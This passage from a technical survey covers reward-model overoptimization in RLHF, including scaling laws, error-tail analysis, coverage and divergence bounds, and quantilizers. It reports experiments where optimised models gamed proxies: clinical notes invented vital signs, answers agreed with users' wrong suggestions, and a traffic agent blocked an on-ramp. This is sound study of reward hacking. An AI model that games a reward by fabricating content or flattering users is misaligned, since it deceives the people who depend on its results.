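The best-known measurements of this rise and fall date from 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score followed

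$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants and RL means reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. By these formulas, the whole gain is gone at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and at about 7.4 times for RL.

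More data and larger proxies gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one. The two findings are compatible, since a run with neither a penalty nor early stopping can continue far past the peak in gold score.

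Later work extended the curves. The RL formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also explain the early rise. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy can gain more than

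$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $q$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, only more data can raise this limit, and it does so very slowly. With $q=1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data term by about 37%. The measured peaks fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

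True value does not always collapse in ordinary training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a standard KL penalty and found that gold reward levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score came without a matching gain in gold reward, but gold reward fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations. In a single exploratory run with a looser penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under two tighter penalties.

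However, the average can stay level while performance on one kind of question falls sharply. After training against a Llama-based proxy, Llama models answered 2% of plain factual questions correctly, down from 35%. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable under penalties that weight large probability ratios more heavily than KL does.

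This transformation doesn't change the order of any two answers, so best-of-$n$ would make the same choices before and after. Whether a proxy's scores have heavy tails can therefore depend partly on the scale used to record them. Capping the scores would rule out the KL counterexample's large gains in proxy score for little KL divergence. But, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a stock-trading agent's capped rewards would not reflect differences among the largest profits and losses.

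### Checking the tail

Heavy-tailed error could explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues looked for it in two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text a language model reads), and Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal for Pythia on random text and for Starling on the Llama text, but were ambiguous for Starling on random text.

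They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet doing so would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would result in the same divergence.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the tails are probably light and that the decline in gold scores comes from dependence between error and true value. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails, or that a better search could find heavy tails in the open models. Their tests measured the score rather than the error, which nobody can compute without the true value. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, but the error could still be heavy-tailed if extreme errors and extreme true values cancelled out.

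Samples miss very rare errors, but a policy can still exploit such errors under a KL penalty. Suppose the error is normal, except that one answer in a billion draws its error from the power law. A sample of 30,000 would almost certainly contain no such answer. Yet a policy that puts probability 0.0001 on errors above a million would still gain at least 100, and its KL divergence would now be about 0.004 nats.

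Extrapolating from the scores in the sample is unreliable too. Statisticians summarise a tail's shape by an index, which is 0.5 for $t^{-2}$ and zero for an exponential. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes that estimating the index from only the most extreme scores reduces bias but increases variance. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in the index between two models takes at least 31,400 prompts per model, if the tail is defined as the top 5% of scores. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 the change was 0.009.

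Zhou also got false readings of heavy tails because the scores had a maximum of 1. These were toxicity scores, not reward-model scores, but the statistical problem is the same. Even if the index were known to be exactly zero, the tail could still be heavy, as it is for the log-normal distribution.

Strictly speaking, a model that produces texts of limited length can't have heavy-tailed scores, because it has only finitely many possible texts and so its scores have a maximum. In practice, it matters whether any text scores very highly relative to the logarithm of its improbability. One can check a particular text, as Kwa and colleagues did, but there are more than $10^{2000}$ texts, too many to check them all. Training can also find texts that don't appear in responses to ordinary prompts. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model under a KL penalty, the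 scores developed a heavy upper tail.

Scores alone can't show whether independence holds. People have to judge the true value of high-scoring answers, and their judgements cover only the range of scores that the policy has already reached. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) infer that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and they call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. The inference is reasonable where designers have only proxy scores and judgements of past behaviour. They also say that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default, but the theorems don't support that claim. The strong effect that Majka and El-Mhamdi prove relies on an error built to be large exactly where true value is lowest.

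## Learned reward models with low average error

People can't check a reward model's score for every possible text, but they can judge a sample of texts and measure the reward model's average error on it. Whether a low average error is good enough depends on where the sample comes from and how far training moves the language model's outputs away from it.

### How people's choices become a reward

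To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which one they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. A lead of 2 points therefore means an 88% chance of being preferred. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. As Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the fit nor the policy trained on it.

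Developers then test the reward model on comparisons they held back. These usually come from the same source as the training data, often the language model before the new training. The test error is therefore an average weighted by how often that model gives each answer. An answer it gives one time in a million contributes a millionth of its error to the average, even if the optimised policy will give that answer every time.

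In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that this mismatch can cause a policy trained on the fitted reward to fail, even when the true reward is linear and the standard fit converges to it. A pessimistic fit, which gives low scores where the data leave the reward uncertain, produces better policies if the data cover enough of the right behaviour.

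### How much regret a small average error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the relation between error and regret for a language model answering a prompt. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the reward model on answers from the reference policy $\pi_0$. The coverage coefficient of another policy $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)},$$

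which is one plus the chi-squared divergence. For a policy that always gives the same answer, it is simply one divided by the reference policy's probability of that answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the answers of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. If $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximises the proxy, the three-step argument behind the uniform-error bound then gives

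$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}},$$

where $J$ is average true reward.

A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret if the reference policy gives every answer at least some minimum probability $p > 0$. Neither coefficient can then exceed $1/p$, so the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p=0.01$, this bound is 0.2. But a language model gives most texts a probability so close to zero that no achievable error would make the guarantee useful.

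But for any fixed error above zero, some reference policy allows a terrible result. Suppose good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the proxy scores bad ones as 1. If the reference policy gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times, the average squared error is only 0.004, and if it does so once in a million times, the error is 0.000004. In both cases, a policy that maximises the proxy gives a bad answer every time.

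A cautious optimiser can remove the second term in the bound, which comes from the optimised policy moving to poorly covered answers. If the optimiser maximises the average proxy score minus $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$, the most by which that score could overstate the policy's true average score, the same three steps show that it loses at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$. This bound doesn't depend on which policy the optimiser chooses.

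No method can avoid the first term. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any way of choosing answers and any coverage level $C$ of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there are a true reward and a proxy with error $\varepsilon$ for which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt C$. For example, if the best answer has a probability of one in 400, always choosing it gives $C=400$, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the worst-case regret is at least 0.05.

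Best-of-$n$ sampling shows both problems. It never multiplies an answer's probability by more than $n$, so its coverage coefficient is at most $n$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the average error of its chosen answers is 0.1 for $n=100$ and 1 for $n=10{,}000$. But if $n$ is too small, the sample may not contain a good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ can do as well as any method if $n is tuned and the reference policy covers good answers in a strict sense, but that it gets worse once $n$ is too large. Their alternative limits chi-squared divergence by sampling answers and rejecting some. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while their method's accuracy didn't fall.

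### The coverage theorem

Most developers use a KL penalty instead. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound for that case which allows the labelled answers to come from any distribution. Training maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

except that the proxy $\hat R$ takes the place of the true reward $R$. Here $\beta$ measures optimisation pressure, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Kwa and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.) Let $\pi_f$ be the policy that maximises this objective for a reward $f$. As with any KL penalty, its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}$.

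Now move gradually from the proxy to the true reward, through the mixtures $(1-t)\hat R+tR$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Each mixture has its own best policy $\pi_t$. If $q$ is the query distribution, from which the labelled answers come, then

$$J_\beta(\pi_R)-J_\beta(\pi_{\hat R})\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{2}\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}\;\mathrm{Var}_q(R-\hat R).$$

The proof first shows that the loss is exactly $\beta/2$ times a weighted average of the error's variance under the policies on the path. It then bounds each of those variances using the variance under $q$, which people can estimate. If no policy on the path gives any answer more than 10 times the probability that $q$ gives it, the error's variance under each of these policies is at most 10 times its variance under $q$. Variance is the right measure because a proxy that overstates every answer's reward by the same amount does no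 harm.

With $\beta=2$ and a variance of 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.1 when the largest ratio is 10, and 10,000 when it is 1,000,000. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact formula shows that the loss can't exceed 1 at this $\beta$, so the bound is uninformative once the ratio passes 100.

The theorem bounds the loss in the penalised objective, which also limits how far average true reward can fall below that of the reference policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so $J_\beta(\pi_0)$ is its average true reward, and $J_\beta(\pi_R)$ is at least as high. If the theorem limits the loss to 0.1, the trained policy's average true reward can therefore be at most 0.1 below the reference policy's.

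When the labels come from the reference policy itself, the penalty limits the ratio. If every reward on the path lies between 0 and 1, no $\pi_t$ can multiply an answer's probability by more than $e^\beta$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta=2$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=10$. To keep the bound at 0.1, the variance has to be below about 0.014 at $\beta=2$ and below about $10^{-6}$ at $\beta=10$.

The example with good and bad answers shows how quickly a penalty can lose its effect as $\beta$ rises. If the reference policy gives a bad answer once in 1,000 times, the policy trained on the proxy gives one 0.7% of the time at $\beta=2$ and 96% of the time at $\beta=10$. The loss in the penalised objective is about 0.011 at $\beta=2$, where the theorem's upper bound is 0.029, and about 1.6 at $\beta=10$, where the bound is 19. To keep bad answers below 1% at $\beta=10$, the reference policy would have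 to give them less than about once in 2 million times.

### Choosing which answers to label

The theorem suggests using a limited number of expert labels where they reduce the largest ratio. The path is unknown because the true reward is unknown. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie within some distance of the current proxy, and consider the best policy for each reward in that range.

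Their envelope distribution takes the highest probability that any of these policies gives each answer, then scales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are only two candidate policies, one giving answers A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other the reverse. The highest probability is 0.9 for both answers, so the envelope gives each 0.5, and the largest ratio of a policy's probability to the envelope's is $0.9/0.5=1.8$. Labelling answers from either policy alone would leave a largest ratio of $0.9/0.1=9$. No distribution can do better than the envelope. If answers are drawn from any distribution $q$ that covers both, the average of the highest probability divided by $q$ is $0.9+0.9=1.8$, and the largest ratio is never smaller than this average.

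In practice, developers can train a model against the uncorrected proxy, sample its answers, and keep the rarer ones more often. The labels then go to answers that optimisation might favour, and developers use those labels to correct the proxy before the final training. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that people typically can't verify the assumption about distance. The envelope also minimises only the ratio, and the corrected proxy still has to be accurate on the answers it selects.

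They tested the method on clinical notes. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a judge model scored them for completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs such as blood pressure, whether or not anyone had measured them. In one transcript the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed made-up figures for five of them, including a blood pressure of 120/80. The judge gave it full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for expert physicians, and another model rewrote the judge's scoring rules after seeing eight labelled notes.

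| After 128 training updates | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage but brought almost no improvement over the untrained model. A simpler method, which took the eight notes directly from the model trained against the uncorrected judge without reweighting them, worked about as well. Its quality after 64 updates was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for ordinary notes.

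Reweighting matters more when the proxy overrates several bad answers by different amounts. In a simulation with four such answers, the model trained on the proxy concentrated on the most overrated one, so labelling its output corrected that error but not the other three. After 64 labels, regret was still above 3.4, compared with below 0.2 using the envelope.

The other main experiment used trivia questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. Before optimisation, the language model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising against the judge raised the error rate to 6.4% at $\beta=1$, 37.7% at $\beta=4$ and 89.5% at $\beta=8$. At $\beta=4$, correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers reduced the error rate only to 33.5%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Seeing every right and wrong answer at least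 once took about 450 draws from the envelope but more than 14,000 from the original model, which rarely gave a wrong answer.

### When no reward in the class is correct

More labels help only if the reward model can represent what they show. The set of reward functions it can represent is its class. Suppose the class contains the true reward and, under every reward in the class, the best answer beats all others by a fixed margin. Kang proves that the loss from always choosing the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. But the exponential rate may be very slow. If two rewards in the class differ only on an answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion times, only about two comparisons in a billion can distinguish them.

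If the class doesn't contain the true reward, part of the regret can remain however much data there is. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove a lower bound for learning from numerical scores. Let $\varepsilon^2$ now be the average squared error of the best reward in the class $F$, and let $N$ be the number of scored answers. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $C$ is again a measure of coverage. For every learning method, some case that satisfies these limits has an expected regret of at least

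$$\frac1{48}\left(\varepsilon\sqrt C+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|F|}{N}}\right).$$

More data shrinks only the second term. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $C=100$, $R_{\max}=1$ and a class of 1,024 rewards, increasing the number of scores from 10,000 to a million reduces the second term in the brackets from about 0.32 to 0.03, but the first stays at 0.1. After multiplying by 1/48, the first term contributes only about 0.002 to the guaranteed regret, so the bound is more informative about what the regret depends on than about its size.

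The first term comes from prompts on which every reward in the class scores two answers equally, although people prefer one of them. Which one they prefer follows no pattern across prompts. The second answer appears only once in every $C$ answers in the data, and the number of prompts grows with the data. With the numbers above, the first answer passes half the time, and the learner has to decide whether the second passes with probability 0.64 or 0.36. It sees on average about one pass-or-fail score for the second answer on each prompt. A method that ignores the class can't do much better, because the data contain too little information about any one prompt.

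If the number of prompts stayed fixed, more data would eventually reveal the right answer to each. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the result as a limit for a given amount of data, not as proof that learning in a fixed environment must fail. The loss in their construction is also within the uniform-error bound. The best reward in the class is wrong by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2C}$ on the rarer answers, which is 0.14 here. The average error is much smaller only because the data rarely include those answers.

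Sometimes the loss comes from how developers fit the reward, and a different method removes it. Lee and colleagues give an example with two kinds of prompt. On easy prompts, the better answer is worth 0.875 and the worse one 0.75. On hard prompts, they are worth 0.125 and 0. The worse answer makes up three quarters of the data on easy prompts but only one quarter on hard prompts. Neither reward in the class can account for the prompt's difficulty, so the worse answer seems to earn higher scores. Fitting the scores directly selects the reward that prefers the worse answer, and the resulting policy loses 0.125 however much data there is. Fitting the differences in score between answers to the same prompt cancels the effect of difficulty and selects the reward that prefers the better answer.

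Collecting new feedback during training doesn't automatically remove the problem either. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for agents that learn this way, again with one part for limited data and another for misspecification. The bounds assume light-tailed noise and a limit on the error at every point, so they don't cover reward models with rare, very large errors.

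### Errors that help training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors make training faster, whereas all these bounds treat error as only harmful. The paper studies policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the policy's current average, and the increase is proportional to how often the policy already gives that answer.

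Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so training pushes both answers up, but it pushes the mediocre one about 89 times as hard. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The best answer is then only 0.2 above average and even rarer than before, so progress nearly stops. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1 avoids this delay, because only the best answer is then above average.

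Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start of training. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and answers that share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one. The theorem is about the speed of training, so it doesn't contradict bounds on the result of complete optimisation.

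They also prove that errors on rare answers are harmless only for a limited time. The highest probability those answers can have without causing harm falls exponentially with the length of training, by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of time in the simplest case. The clinical notes show the same pattern. After 32 updates, 0.5% of notes had three or more invented vital signs, whichever labels were used to correct the judge. After 64 updates, the share was 15.1% with the judge corrected using ordinary notes and 2.1% with the one corrected using envelope notes.

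The usual accuracy score for a reward model, the share of comparisons in which it ranks the better answer first, ignores all this. It counts a helpful underrating of a mediocre answer as a mistake, with the same weight as an error that training will exploit. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version that does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the reward model scores the worse answers below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the truth. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is still a poor guide to which reward model to use.

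The same reasoning applies when a program can check the answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, using one of two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught it both. But in other cases with a similar gap, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the stricter reward. So knowing how likely the model is to follow each instruction at the start isn't enough to choose between the rewards.

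## Guarantees for policies that stay close to trusted behaviour

Every bound on a learned reward model weakens as training moves the policy away from behaviour that people have checked. Designers can start from a reference policy they trust and limit how far a new policy may depart from it. The resulting guarantee depends on what they know about the proxy's errors under the reference policy.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

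Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the states and actions that the reference policy $\pi_0$ visits. Elsewhere, the proxy can be wrong by any amount. A learned reward that fits its data well meets this condition. For example, if its average squared error under $\pi_0$ is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

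To derive a guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has average 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Call the rescaled true reward $Z$ and the rescaled proxy $\hat Z$. The proxy then splits into two parts,

$$\hat Z=\rho Z+W,$$

where $W$ has average 0, variance $1-\rho^2$ and no correlation with $Z$ under the reference policy. A new policy $\pi$ can raise the proxy score by raising $Z$, which is good, or by raising $W$, which is useless. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the useless part:

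$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)W(s,a)\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}.$$

Subtracting this from the proxy gain and dividing by $\rho$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat Z]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. The bound applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

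Suppose an agent makes a single choice, $\rho$ is 0.8, and proxy scores under the reference policy are normally distributed. The new policy chooses as the reference policy would, but only among options whose proxy score is in some top fraction.

| Options kept | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
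| Top 30% | 1.16 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −4.1 | 2.13 |

The guarantee is strongest for about the top 30% of options and has disappeared by the top 10%, although true reward keeps rising when it and the proxy are jointly normal. The bound is pessimistic because it must also cover cases where the true reward follows the proxy closely but drops sharply within the top 1%. In such a case, the correlation can still be 0.8 while options in that top 1% average about 3.6 standard deviations below the reference policy.

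The proxy gain can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the guaranteed gain is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$. Despite the factor $1/\rho$, this limit is lower for a worse proxy. The multiplier is 0.5 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.15 at 0.3.

Maximising the bound amounts to maximising

$$J(\pi,\hat R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

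where $\sigma_{\hat R}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The bound is zero for the reference policy itself, so the policy that maximises it can't be worse than the reference policy. It may be no better, however. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the reference policy by both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero.

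### Penalties on actions and on visit counts

Developers usually penalise changes in action probabilities, because these are easy to compute. The bound instead uses visit counts, which can change a lot over many steps even when action probabilities change little. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a good state and −1 per step in a bad state that it can never leave, and the proxy swaps these two rewards. The agent starts in the good state and moves to the bad one with probability 1% per step under the reference policy and 2% under a new policy. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only about 0.004 nats per step, but with $\gamma=0.99$, the bad state's share of the visit counts rises from 50% to 66%, and true reward falls from about 0 to −0.33.

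The proxy can still correlate with the true reward overall if the agent sometimes starts in other states, where the two agree. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects KL, chi-squared and all similar divergences between action probabilities. For any of these divergences, however steeply the penalty rises, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised proxy score but lowers true reward.

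The two kinds of penalty are identical for a language model that gives one answer to a prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools over many steps and can't fully predict the results.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, an agent trained without a penalty stopped its car on the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving but left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. The proxy for blood glucose control prioritised the cost of insulin, and the proxy for pandemic policy ignored political costs. In the language-model test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a small one supplied the proxy. In a small grid world, standing in a sprinkler made all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

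| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In traffic and glucose control, the chi-squared penalty came close to training on the true reward, which gave −0.93 and −43.4 respectively. In the pandemic simulation, it remained far from the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. For language models, its main advantage over KL was reliability. Judged by GPT-4o mini, the answers of the five models trained with a chi-squared penalty beat the reference model's 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 12% to 54% for KL.

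These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers wouldn't know in practice. In traffic and glucose control, the best $\lambda$ was a fifth of $\sigma_{\hat R}$, and the theorem supports a penalty that weak only if the correlation is at least 0.98. At $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}$, which should be safe whatever the correlation, the glucose agent scored −113.3, well below the reference policy. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the algorithm's results, because the algorithm estimates the divergence with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and because training may not find the best policy.

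### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) limits the choice itself by ranking the options in a reference distribution by proxy score and picking at random from the top fraction $q$, as in the single-choice example above. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, suggests basing the reference distribution on how likely a person is to take each action.

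The guarantee takes one line to prove. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most $1/q$. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the hidden cost of option $a$, and $P$ and $p_0$ are the quantilizer's and the reference distribution's probabilities, then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{p_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\sum_a p_0(a)\,c(a).$$

If the average cost under the reference distribution is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.1, even if nobody knows which options are costly.

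A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score of any rule that meets this guarantee for every possible cost. If all the cost falls on a single option, the guarantee holds only if the rule chooses that option at most $1/q$ times as often as the reference distribution does. Any option could be the costly one, so this cap applies to all of them. The average proxy score is therefore highest when the rule raises the highest-scoring options to the cap, as a quantilizer does.

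A smaller $q$ raises the proxy score but loosens the limit on cost. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution, and true value is the score minus the hidden cost. If the average cost under that distribution is 0.001, the guaranteed true value is $1-q/2-0.001/q$. This is about 0.50 for plain imitation ($q=1$), peaks at about 0.955 when $q\approx0.045$, and then falls to 0.895 at $q=0.01$ and slightly below zero at $q=0.001$.

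GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. But developers can approximate one with a language model by drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores.

The guarantee is of little use if the reference distribution is already dangerous. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.05, then at $q=0.01$ the bound is 5, which is above the maximum possible cost. MIRI notes a subtler problem when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. The reference distribution may do well on average because large benefits offset large costs, but the quantilizer's guarantee only limits how much the costs grow and doesn't preserve the benefits.

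Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent makes the same rare choice three times in a row. Under the reference distribution, the agent makes that choice 1% of the time, so the disaster has a probability of one in a million. If the choice has the highest proxy score at every step, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ makes it every time, and the disaster is certain. The probability increases by a factor of 100 at each step, which is a factor of a million over three steps.

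Ranking whole sequences of actions restores the original guarantee but loses most of the gain. Over 100 independent steps with normally distributed scores, the top 1% of sequences score about 0.27 standard deviations per step above the average, compared with 2.67 when choosing from the top 1% of actions separately at each step.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines another condition, that hidden costs are never negative. In other words, the proxy may overrate options but not underrate them. Let the demonstrations that define the reference distribution have an average hidden cost of at most $k$. If the proxy can also underrate an option by up to $c$, the possible loss rises from $k/q$ to

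$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

With $k=0.001$ and $q=0.1$, allowing underrating of 0.1 raises the possible loss from 0.01 to 0.91. The average cost in the demonstrations can be low because some actions do good that the proxy misses, which offsets the harm from others. The quantilizer may discard those good actions and keep the harmful ones. If there is no limit on error in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

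Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, drawn from video games and simulations, with modified rewards. In all three, quantilizers did better by the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They did much better than plain imitation only in Hopper, where the proxy was a one-legged robot's forward lean, and only at $q=0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task that satisfied the condition on costs. A lack of data may partly explain this, since the quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring games, and the top tenth of the 380 pinball games is only 38.

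### Penalties as worst-case guarantees

A policy's penalised proxy score can also equal the lowest true reward the policy could get, given some set of possible errors in the proxy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved a result of this kind for training with a bonus for random behaviour, which is equivalent to a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random choice. Brekelmans and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to other reference policies and other divergences.

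For a single choice, let $\Delta=\hat R-R$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates each option, and let the KL penalty have weight $1/\beta$, as in the coverage theorem. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\min_{\Delta:\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}]\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R-\Delta].$$

The proof uses a standard inequality, which is true of any $\Delta$:

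$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}].$$

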